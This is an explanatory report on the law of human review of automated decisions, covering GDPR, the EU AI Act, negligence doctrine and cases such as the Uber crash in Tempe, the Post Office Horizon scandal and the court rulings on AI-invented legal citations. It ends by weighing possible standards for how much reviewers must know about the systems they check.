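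Canadian departments must also keep the right to access and test commercial software they use for automated decisions, and they must consult qualified experts on higher-impact systems. These duties make inspection possible, but departments can assign the inspection to specialists, so the employees who handle individual cases do not have to read the code.

### Reviewing the basis of a medical recommendation

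Of these rules, a clause in US medical-device law comes closest to requiring reviewers to understand individual results. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis for" its recommendations. The intention must be that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding how to diagnose or treat a patient.

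This is a condition for the software's exemption and doesn't oblige a doctor to review anything. A company whose product fails the condition may still be able to sell it as a medical device supervised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so programs like those that advised radiologists on mammograms or marked growths during a colonoscopy would not qualify, even if they explained their suggestions well.

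The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The guidance recommends that companies describe in plain language the software's logic or methods, the data it relies on and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software alert the professional to relevant information about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected input data. Such a warning might have helped the Allegheny call workers.

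The FDA also considers how much time the professional has. It does not consider software for time-critical decisions suitable for the exemption, because the user may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation before acting on it. Rules on benefits or recruitment could use the same reasoning, since an office that gives a reviewer less than a minute per case has in effect made every decision time-critical.

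A doctor who can examine the basis of a recommendation may still misjudge it. The dermatology assistant CORA gave citations, the kind of basis the clause is meant to cover, and physicians often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

### What a compliant review could still miss

A benefits office could follow the rules on human review and keep paying the wrong amounts. Suppose the officer is competent, knows the program's general limits, has the power to change an award and opens every payslip. The officer could still approve the £70 award that should be £80, because the earnings figure matches the payslip and no rule requires the officer to calculate the award.

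A regulator could argue that a competent officer would do the calculation when it takes two minutes and the claimant's rent depends on it. For a simple formula, that seems a fair reading of "competence" and of the duty to consider all the relevant data. But an office could point out that no statute or guidance mentions the calculation. The argument would fail for a fraud score, because nobody can recalculate one from the law.

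Organisations have separate duties to test their systems. The ICO's audit materials, for example, call for a documented test plan with a sampling method, a sample size and target accuracy rates. An office could meet these expectations if it had a small team recalculate a random sample of awards and a programmer inspect the code. Bank supervisors go further and expect specialists to validate models independently.

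The table orders the rules roughly by how much they require the reviewer to know about the system.

| Rule | Who must know what | What the reviewer must do | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | The reviewer: enough to change the decision competently | Consider all the relevant data and have a real influence on the result | National data protection authorities | 25 May 2018 |
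| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Overseers and contact persons: whatever competence and training their function requires | Oversee and, if necessary, override decisions; explain and review them on request | National data protection and labour authorities | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | The reviewer: how to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | California Privacy Protection Agency and the state attorney general | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using the technology |
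| UK GDPR, Article 22A, with the draft guidance | The reviewer: the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Assess every case before the decision takes effect | ICO | 5 February 2026; guidance published in draft in March 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | People assigned to oversight: relevant capacities and limitations, automation bias, and how to interpret the output | Monitor the system, and override or stop it when necessary | National market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
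| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people: the competence and training needed to verify a biometric match | Confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, subject to exceptions | National market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal employees: the system's design, function and implementation, from level II upwards | Review, explain and oversee the system; take the final decision at levels III and IV | Treasury Board of Canada, through internal government rules | April 2020 |
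| US medical-software exemption | Health professionals: the basis of each recommendation, which the software must let them review | No duty to review; the software must not be intended as the primary basis for the decision | FDA | December 2016; guidance revised in January 2026 |

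## When is a reviewer at fault for missing an error?

Whether a benefits officer is to blame for approving the £70 award that should be £80 is mainly a question of negligence, the area of law that deals with carelessness. According to the legal publication Lawfare, a claimant must show a duty, a breach of it, an injury and a causal link between the breach and the injury, and must prove that each is more likely than not. The details vary between countries, and the examples here come mostly from England and the United States.

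A duty of care is a legal duty to look out for another person's interests. Doctors owe one to their patients, but a benefits officer may not owe one to claimants. In the 1980s the English Court of Appeal held in Jones v Department of Employment that an officer who had wrongly refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care, partly because the claimant could appeal. In the United States, the law professor Andrew Selbst notes in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), negligence law covers medicine, driving and financial advice but generally not hiring, lending or policing. Many people harmed when a reviewer misses an error will therefore have to rely on an appeal or on data protection law.

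A breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same role would take. Courts don't lower this standard for beginners. For example, an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver. For professionals, English courts usually ask whether a responsible body of people in the same profession would have accepted what the person did.

One way to decide how much care is reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. It is careless to skip a precaution if

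cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose that recalculating an award costs the office £5 in staff time, that one award in 100 is wrong, and that a typical error costs the claimant £10 a week for a year, or £520. The expected harm is 0.01 × £520 = £5.20, so recalculating is only just worth it. But an award of £0 to someone with a small part-time job looks odd. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it should have been £80 a week, the expected harm over a year is 0.3 × £80 × 52 = £1,248, and an officer who approves the award without opening the payslip is plainly careless. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, but it shows why they expect more care when there is a visible warning sign.

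The claimant also has to show that proper care would have made a difference. Suppose an officer approves a file without reading it and misses an error. If careful officers catch 60 per cent of errors of that kind, a careful review would probably have caught this one. If they catch only 35 per cent, it probably would not have, and the claim may fail even though the officer never read the file. A reviewer may therefore escape liability for not attempting an almost impossible task. Other evidence about the particular file can change the result.

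Applied to the four faults in the invented benefit system, these tests give different answers.

| Fault | Could a careful officer have found it? | Who is most likely at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk typed earnings of £600 instead of £60 | Yes, by opening the payslip | The clerk, and the officer if the payslip was in the file and there was time to read it |
| The code leaves out the £20 threshold | Yes, but only by calculating the award | The programmers and testers, and the officer only if calculating awards was part of the job |
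| The specification says £20 where the statute says £40 | Only by working from the statute | The designers, and the office if it never had anyone compare the two |
| An honest claimant receives a fraud score of 0.8 | Only if the file contains evidence of honesty | The officer if they ignored that evidence; otherwise perhaps nobody |

### Citations that anyone could look up

Lawyers who cite invented cases to a court are most like the officer who never opens the payslip. AI chatbots sometimes make up cases that sound real, but a lawyer can look a case up in minutes without knowing how the chatbot works.

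The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025) dealt with two examples in England. In the first, a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. One of the reference numbers belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. She denied using AI tools for her research. The court never established where the citations came from, but said she could have checked them on the National Archives website or in a law library. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

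The court treated the people around her differently according to their role and what they knew. It found that a paralegal at the law centre was not at fault in any way, because she had passed the other side's questions to her supervisor and the barrister and followed their instructions. Her supervisor, a solicitor, had not usually checked barristers' citations. The court criticised him mainly for approving a reply that dismissed the problem after the council's lawyer wrote to say that the cases did not exist, and it referred him to his regulator.

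In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including one attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The High Court called this a "lamentable failure" to check. But it did not refer a barrister who had read the documents and said nothing about the citations. He had advised against making the application and had not put the documents before the court himself, so it was arguable whether checking citations was part of his task. A reviewer's duty likewise depends on what the employer has asked them to review.

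In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a leading American decision, the Fifth Circuit appeals court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a lawyer's brief. The court concluded that she had used AI to write much or all of the brief and had not checked it. It fined her $2,500, partly because she had given misleading answers about what happened. The court wrote that ignorance of the risks of AI is no longer an excuse, if it ever was one. It had earlier considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-written text, but decided the existing duty of accuracy was enough.

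Other American courts have focused on lawyers' failure to check their citations. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court fined the lawyers $15,000 each without expressly finding that they had used AI. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes another Sixth Circuit ruling, in which the judges said that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". Good intentions are not a complete defence. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit judged a lawyer's conduct objectively, although she said she had not meant to mislead anyone.

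These decisions concern professional discipline and legal costs, not claims by injured people, and the most serious penalties require more than carelessness. In England, a lawyer who submits false material commits contempt of court only if they know it is false or don't honestly believe it is true.

The check is also becoming harder. The Fifth Circuit observed that AI tools now often attach false quotations or statements of law to real cases. In the brief, the lawyer said that one real case had reversed a penalty, when it had upheld it. A reviewer who only confirmed that the case existed would have missed this error. A reviewer has to read and understand the decision, which takes time and legal training.

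### Errors that a careful user can't detect

Selbst argues that negligence law fits badly where no such check exists. He distinguishes AI that copies a human ability from AI that is meant to exceed one. If software in a car mistakes a bus for open road, anyone watching can see the error. But a hospital may buy a diagnostic tool because it finds patterns that doctors can't see. When the tool suggests a rare disease that the doctor had not considered, the doctor has no principled way to decide whether the tool is right.

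Sometimes nobody can tell, even afterwards, whether an algorithm's recommendation was wrong. If a tool recommends an unusual treatment and the patient gets worse, the patient might have done even worse on the usual treatment. In other cases, such as a missed diagnosis, the harm reveals the error, but too late for the doctor to act on it.

Selbst therefore concludes that if it was reasonable to adopt the tool, it can't later be unreasonable to miss an error that no human could detect. A court that held the doctor liable anyway would be imposing strict liability, meaning liability without carelessness, but otherwise the patient would go uncompensated. The tool may reduce injuries overall, but the people it does injure would regularly lose their claims.

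Selbst accepts several limits to this argument. Users must still reject output that is obviously wrong. Some models can also be built so that experts can see a suspicious pattern. For example, one model learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because hospitals had treated asthma patients sooner and more intensively. A doctor who saw that link and followed the model anyway might be negligent. Users may also learn over time which cases a system gets wrong, as staff did with a sepsis-detection tool at Duke, an American hospital system. Selbst doubts this will happen often enough without new rules, because companies keep their systems' failures secret and the same kind of system may behave differently in each workplace.

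Some lawyers are more optimistic about existing law. The retired American judge Brian MacKenzie, in *AI Tort Liability* (2025), suggests that established negligence principles may be enough even for AI that acts without direct supervision. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to develop negligence law gradually, for example by widening the duty of care to cover some economic and emotional injuries.

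*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes judging the algorithm instead of its user. An algorithm would count as negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all humans and algorithms doing the same work. Suppose caseworkers wrongly stop 30 payments in every 1,000, a program wrongly stops 10, and each handles half of the cases. The combined rate is 20 in 1,000, so the program passes. This test avoids asking whether a reviewer could have seen an invisible error. But the ten people whose payments the program wrongly stopped would have no claim under it, which is the gap Selbst describes. *Humans Outside the Loop* instead proposes moving liability from the people who use a system to those who make the choices behind it.

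Selbst's argument applies much less to rule-based programs. An officer can detect a wrong award by recalculating it, so fault depends only on whether they had the time and instructions to do so. Even with a trained model, the reviewer often has to decide more than whether the score is right. An officer may be unable to tell that a score of 0.8 is too high but can still see that nothing else in the file justifies stopping the payment. The call workers in Allegheny County compensated for many wrong risk scores by judging the family for themselves. A court could ask whether a reviewer took reasonable care over this broader decision without expecting them to find a fault in the model. Selbst's argument is strongest where the software's output is the only evidence.

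### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

In American malpractice trials, jurors often decide whether a doctor was careless. Two experiments have tested how the public might judge a doctor who used AI. Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it.

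Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than a thousand people about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted it, but 50 per cent did if the system had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 79 and 64 per cent. In both cases, the figure without any AI fell in between. For the brain bleed, people were more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled the system if they knew how often it raised false alarms.

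Such attitudes could push doctors to defer to the software. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI warning leaves a record that the patient's lawyer can use, while one who accepts a wrong all-clear can cite it in their defence. Selbst mentions a similar problem with programs that warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Doctors who see too many false warnings start to ignore them, and the program logs every warning they ignore.

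The participants in both experiments read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. The participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, which can make an error look more obvious than it was. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which facts influence people than of how often doctors would lose in court.

### The person nearest to the accident

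People may also blame a user who had little control over what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a user to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. In her account, the user takes the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But no instrument in the control room showed the level of cooling water directly. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

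Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about who is legally liable, and she gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had traced it to the software before the story became widely known. Her argument is a reason to ask what information and power operators had before deciding how much they are at fault, but it doesn't show that they are blameless.

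The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why both questions matter. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Video showed her looking down just before the impact. Within days, as Elish recounts, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

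The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found serious failings at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The company had also cut the crew from two people to one, rarely checked the video of its drivers at work, and did too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

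Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. VentureBeat's *When AI hurts people, who is held responsible* predicted a landmark case, but no jury decided it. In July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Unlike a doctor with an inscrutable diagnosis, the driver could have detected the danger simply by looking at the road. But people are bad at the task she was given. Selbst sees two ways for the law to respond. It can demand unusual concentration from anyone who accepts the job, which may discourage people from using the technology, or it can demand only what an average person can manage, which leaves more victims without compensation. In office work too, a caseworker who approves files while watching television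 is personally careless, but one who misses an error after approving 400 correct results in a row may only have reached a limit that the employer should have planned for.

### Blamed for the computer's mistakes

The problem was reversed in the Post Office Horizon scandal, where the people using the software said its results were wrong and the organisation behind it trusted the computer instead of them.

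Subpostmasters run local post office branches in the UK under contract. From about 2000 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu, which calculated how much cash each branch should have. If Horizon showed £12,000 and the subpostmaster counted £10,000, recounting the cash would confirm the £2,000 shortfall but not show whether money had gone missing or the £12,000 figure was wrong. To find that out, the subpostmaster needed full transaction records and information about known faults, much of which only the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

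The Post Office generally demanded that subpostmasters make up the difference. One of them, Lee Castleton, called its helpline dozens of times about shortfalls at his branch in Yorkshire. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a judge held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost and also had to pay about £321,000 in legal costs.

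Courts also convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases connected with Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the others.

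Defendants found it harder to challenge the figures because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as ineffective and burdensome. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts a record. But a defendant who does doubt it needs evidence of a fault, and in the Horizon cases the prosecutor often had that evidence and failed to hand it over.

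Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested that a new rule might leave out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed.

The Post Office scandal shows the danger of a reviewer blaming the user for an unexplained result. A subpostmaster who reported a shortfall did what a careful reviewer should do. The Post Office's own staff and Fujitsu's engineers were the ones who could investigate it, and repeated complaints from different branches gave them a reason to. The solicitor in *Ayinde* also got into trouble for failing to act on a clear warning.

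### The reviewer's fault and the employer's

An injured person will usually sue the organisation, not the reviewer. In England and the United States, an employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, even if the employer itself was careful. This is called vicarious liability, and it means the injured person doesn't have to rely on the reviewer's savings for compensation. But it applies only if an employee was careless, so it doesn't help if the reviewer did everything a reasonable person could.

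The employer may also be at fault in its own right. Suppose an office gives a reviewer 500 files a day, less than a minute each, and the payslips are in another system that takes five minutes to open. A reviewer who approves the £0 award under those conditions may have worked as carefully as anyone could. The office set the workload and made the payslips slow to check, and a claimant to whom it owed a duty could argue that this was careless. Breaching the statutory duties to train reviewers and give them enough support would strengthen that argument, but would not automatically prove negligence.

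An employer can still discipline or dismiss a reviewer, professional regulators can punish them, and prosecutors can charge them, as they charged the driver in Tempe. A reviewer who doesn't have enough time or information to check results should therefore tell the employer in writing. An employer that knew about the problem will find it harder to argue that the reviewer alone was at fault.

In the European Union, each country's own law still mostly governs liability for carelessness. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that the Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025 and has nothing to replace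 it. The proposal would have done little for most victims of a reviewer's mistake anyway, because its preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision, on the ground that the damage could be traced to that person.

A revised Product Liability Directive is still going ahead, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers, including software developers, liable for defective products even if they were not careless. According to Bauer, it requires disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient could use it but someone whose benefit was underpaid could not. That claimant might instead seek compensation under the GDPR if the office broke data protection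 law.

The directive also covers cases where both the software and a person failed. If a defective program overlooks a tumour and a radiologist carelessly misses it too, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist.

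## How much familiarity could the law reasonably demand?

Lawmakers could ask more of reviewers than they do now, or more of the organisations that employ them. A standard is useful if people can meet it, if meeting it leads them to catch errors, and if a court or regulator can verify that they have met it. The table applies these three tests to five possible standards.

| Standard | Can people meet it? | Would it catch errors? | Could a court or regulator verify it? |
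|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can recalculate the result | Yes for a benefit formula, no for a fraud score | Yes, if the reviewer works from the original records and the statute | Yes, by repeating some of the calculations |
| The reviewer can read the program | Few caseworkers could | Some coding errors, but hardly any wrong fraud scores | The skill is easy to test, but its use is not |
| The reviewer knows the task, the system's purpose and its known failures, and has evidence from outside the system | Yes, with training and enough time | Many, but far from all | Training and access to records, yes; attention, only partly |
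| The organisation shows by measurement that its reviewers catch enough errors | Yes, unless it handles very few cases | Only indirectly, by exposing weak review | Yes, if the regulator can inspect the tests |
| Institutions approve, test or ban the system | Yes, at some cost | Widespread faults more than isolated ones | Mostly, from documents and test results |

The law could reasonably require an office that uses a benefit formula to be able to recalculate any award. For a trained model, it can require reviewers to know the work and have independent evidence about the case, and it can make the organisation prove that this is enough for them to find errors.

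How much familiarity the law can reasonably demand depends largely on what the reviewer is there to do. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers who worry about an algorithm's weaknesses add a person to the process, assuming that people are good at whatever software does badly. They often don't realise that the combination has problems of its own and needs its own rules. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to decide first which role the person should play, and then write rules that let people succeed in it. For example, an officer checking for wrong awards needs payslips and a calculator, while one whose role is to listen to claimants needs time and some discretion.

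### Recalculating the result

The Houston judge's concern that teachers could not verify their scores supports a standard of recalculation, although he was thinking of the people a decision affects, not reviewers. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) quotes legal scholar Maja Brkan on where such a standard could work. She considers in-depth review much more feasible when a decision is a simple sum of data about one person than when it rests on complex relations between many datasets.

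The obvious objection is cost. Another is that people make mistakes too. An officer who does one calculation after another will sometimes get one wrong. Green would leave decisions mainly or entirely to software when they need little discretion and the software has proved trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make them worse.

When an officer's calculation doesn't match the original award, the office can repeat the calculation before deciding whether to change the award. Suppose officers recalculate 500 correct awards and make a mistake in 2 per cent of them. Repeating those ten calculations at 20 minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, but no claimant receives the wrong amount because of an officer's mistake.

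The law could also limit the work involved by requiring an office to be able to recalculate any award, but to do so only when a claimant disputes the amount, when the result looks odd, and for a random sample. The office would then have to keep the original records and a readable version of the rules. The Dutch tax administration's incomplete records of its selection tools would not have met this requirement.

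An inspector could easily verify compliance by picking 50 files and asking staff to recalculate the results. But if the law required staff to recalculate every kind of result, it would in effect ban trained models, including some that are more accurate than the officers they assist.

### Reading the program

People who have fought for access to code, such as Corey Pickett's lawyers and the Italian teachers, wanted somebody to be able to examine it. Green thinks judging whether an algorithm is trustworthy requires access to its source code, training data and development process. Neither position requires every caseworker to be a programmer.

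If the law required reviewers to be able to program, employers could easily check this with an exam. But a reviewer who passed might still never open the code, and reading it wouldn't settle whether a disputed fraud score is right. The requirement would also make it harder to hire people who know benefits law.

A defender of the standard could reply that some programs are short enough for anyone to follow. An officer who can't program could still read "take away half of all earnings above £20" and notice that the statute exempts £40. The law could therefore require offices to write out a rule-based program in ordinary language, as Italy's Council of State in effect did. It could also require them to have a specialist test whether the code follows that description.

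A regulator can check whether this inspection is possible and whether it has taken place. It can ask for a working copy of the program, the list of changes, the specialist's findings and the contract that gives the office access to the code.

### Knowing the work and having other evidence

In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) argues that EU law doesn't adequately address the quality of the people who review algorithms. She wants organisations to set criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character, and to assess reviewers against them in the impact assessments that EU law already requires for many of these systems. Her proposals include detailed job descriptions, continuing training, and protection against retaliation for staff who challenge a system.

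Character matters to Levitina because reviewers can bring their own prejudices into a decision they are supposed to correct. A course on the software will not end an officer's distrust of foreign claimants. But the qualities she lists include prudence and benevolence, which no court can measure, and an employer could use a vague test of character to remove reviewers who disagree with the software too often. Levitina also wants reviewers to be able to explain why they overrode a result and what they expected to happen. This conduct is easier to judge, because an auditor can compare the explanations across similar cases.

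Professional qualifications are even easier to verify. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that Washington State passed a law this year that will require a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. A medical licence is good evidence of task familiarity, though it doesn't show that the physician read the patient's file.

Green doubts that better-trained reviewers can solve the problem. He relies on an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. Organisations adopt software because it does a task better than people, then ask the same people to judge whether it has done the task well. Green concludes that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one, and that more training can't overcome this difficulty. According to Brkan, a reviewer may also struggle to justify departing from a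 result based on far more data than a person can analyse.

The experience of call workers in Allegheny County suggests that a reviewer can catch an error without predicting better than the tool in general. The workers had information about each family that the tool lacked, and one such fact can be enough to show that a particular result is wrong. A benefits officer with a letter from the claimant's employer is in the same position.

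The law should therefore give as much attention to evidence from outside the system as to training. A statute could list the documents a reviewer must be able to open and require the office to contact the claimant before it stops a payment. If the office has nothing about the claimant except the score, the reviewer cannot test the score, and the office should not stop the payment.

Digital records can prove that somebody pressed a button or ticked a box, but they may not show a court whether the reviewer used this knowledge. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, argues that human oversight appeals to lawmakers partly because it is easy to build into a system and easy to observe. She fears that oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

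More detailed records would help. If they show that an officer approved a file after 40 seconds and never opened the payslip, a court can conclude that the officer didn't check the earnings. But if the payslip was open for five minutes, the court still can't tell whether the officer compared the figures. To find out, someone has to test what the officer notices.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

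Lazcoz and de Hert provide a legal basis for such tests. They treat human review more as part of an organisation's accountability under the GDPR than as an individual right. The organisation must take responsibility for its use of personal data and demonstrate that it complies. On this view, it must be able to show that its reviewers contribute to lawful, fair and accurate decisions.

Lazcoz and de Hert add that nobody can detect automation bias in a single decision. When an officer agrees with a correct score, the outcome is the same whether the officer studied the file for ten minutes or ignored it. They therefore disagree with Noto La Diega, who would judge case by case whether human involvement was meaningful. Lazcoz and de Hert would look for patterns across many decisions and record them in a data protection impact assessment, a document that organisations must prepare before high-risk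 processing begins and should keep up to date.

Under their interpretation, an organisation should try a different division of work if it finds that its reviewers don't make decisions fairer or more accurate, or that they routinely approve whatever the software produces. If nothing helps, its decisions count as solely automated, and Article 22 prohibits them unless an exception applies. If the courts accept this interpretation, regulators could act on poor test results without a new statute.

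Green would similarly place the burden of proof on public agencies, presuming that human oversight is ineffective until an agency shows otherwise. The agency or its developer would first run an experiment in which members of the public use the algorithm, which is quick and cheap and can reveal problems early. It would then test the people who do the job, and go ahead only if they could perform the oversight expected of them and made better decisions with the algorithm. After the launch, it would keep monitoring them, for example by checking whether they override results more often for one racial group than for another. None of the policies in his 2022 survey required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

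It is difficult to decide how many errors a reviewer must catch. A minimum hit rate is not enough, as the reviewer from earlier sections shows. On a day with 500 decisions, that reviewer catches three of five errors and wrongly rejects about 25 correct results. Suppose again that each error costs a claimant £520 over a year, a recalculation costs £5, and the reviewer's day costs £120.

- If a colleague recalculates all 28 rejected results, the office spends about £260 to save claimants £1,560.
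- If the reviewer simply replaces each rejected result with a different one, and each new error is as costly as the old ones, the reviewer saves claimants £1,560 but costs them about £13,000.

The hit rate is 60 per cent in both cases. A regulator should therefore ask how many wrong decisions remain at the end of the process, and require enough seeded errors to estimate that number reliably. With only about 20 seeded errors, an office could not reliably show that it met a legal minimum, so small offices may need to pool their tests.

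Offices would also have an incentive to plant easy errors. A regulator could prevent this by supplying the errors itself, or by having another office write them. Seeding errors among fraud scores is harder, because the office needs cases where it already knows whether the person committed fraud. Closed investigations can supply some, but they mostly concern people whom the old system selected for investigation.

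Koulu's article suggests a different objection. She argues that legal decisions depend on the decision-maker's discretion and on an encounter in which the affected person feels heard. A hit rate measures neither. Claimants may want to explain to somebody why the rent is late even when their award is correct, and if it is wrong, knowing that the office catches 90 per cent of errors does not help them. Measuring reviewers should therefore supplement, not replace, the right to have a person reconsider one's own case.

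### Approving the system before anyone uses it

Green's own remedy would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm in important decisions to justify it in writing, publish the justification and obtain approval from the public or an elected body before any reviewer sees a case.

The agency would first show in its written report that the use doesn't cross a red line. Green draws that line at uses so unjust that no gain in accuracy could make them acceptable, and his examples include police facial recognition. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake. Green uses "discretion" to mean judgement about individual circumstances that nobody can settle with a rule in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy only if it has passed rigorous tests for the task and is open to scrutiny. He combines the two questions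 as follows.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows that it helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows that it helps |

A well-tested benefit formula belongs in the bottom left. A fraud score predicts the chance of fraud, but deciding whether to stop somebody's income requires discretion, so the score belongs on the right. An office could use it only with good evidence that it improves officers' decisions.

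Green illustrates the problem with *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the program in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. He thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use in sentencing, instead of relying on judges to correct it.

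Green also wants to move responsibility to the people who choose a system. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would still hold the investigators partly responsible, but he would blame them less if the agency should not have used the system or had no reason to expect them to catch its errors.

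For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts. A 2018 ordinance there requires city departments to get the City Council's permission before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could use the existing American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

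However, councillors may not be able to judge a statistical model, and the agency that wants the model writes the report. A majority may also be willing to approve a system that treats an unpopular group badly, such as people suspected of benefit fraud. Green accepts that public participation in such decisions remains an open challenge. His red lines offer minorities some protection, and independent specialists could test the agency's claims before the vote. Approval of one version of the program would be little evidence that a later version is sound, so a council would need to require new tests after important changes.

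A stricter law could ban systems that nobody can check. Green would not let governments adopt algorithms that have known flaws or are hidden from public scrutiny, a rule that would exclude teacher ratings like Houston's. The main argument against a wider ban is that a model may be more accurate than people even though nobody can explain its individual results. Banning it would harm the people it would have treated correctly.

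The answer depends on what counts as checking. If investigators examine a random group of claimants, they can compare the model's scores with their findings and learn how often it is wrong overall. A ban could exempt such a model and still cover models whose results nobody can compare with the facts, the law or a reliable test. A court could apply this version of the ban by asking the agency for the comparison.

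### How banks divide the work

Bank regulators in the United States have long expected different people to build, use and test a model. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance that many descriptions of the subject still cite. The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means that objective experts critically examine a model and get its faults corrected, from its development until the bank stops using it.

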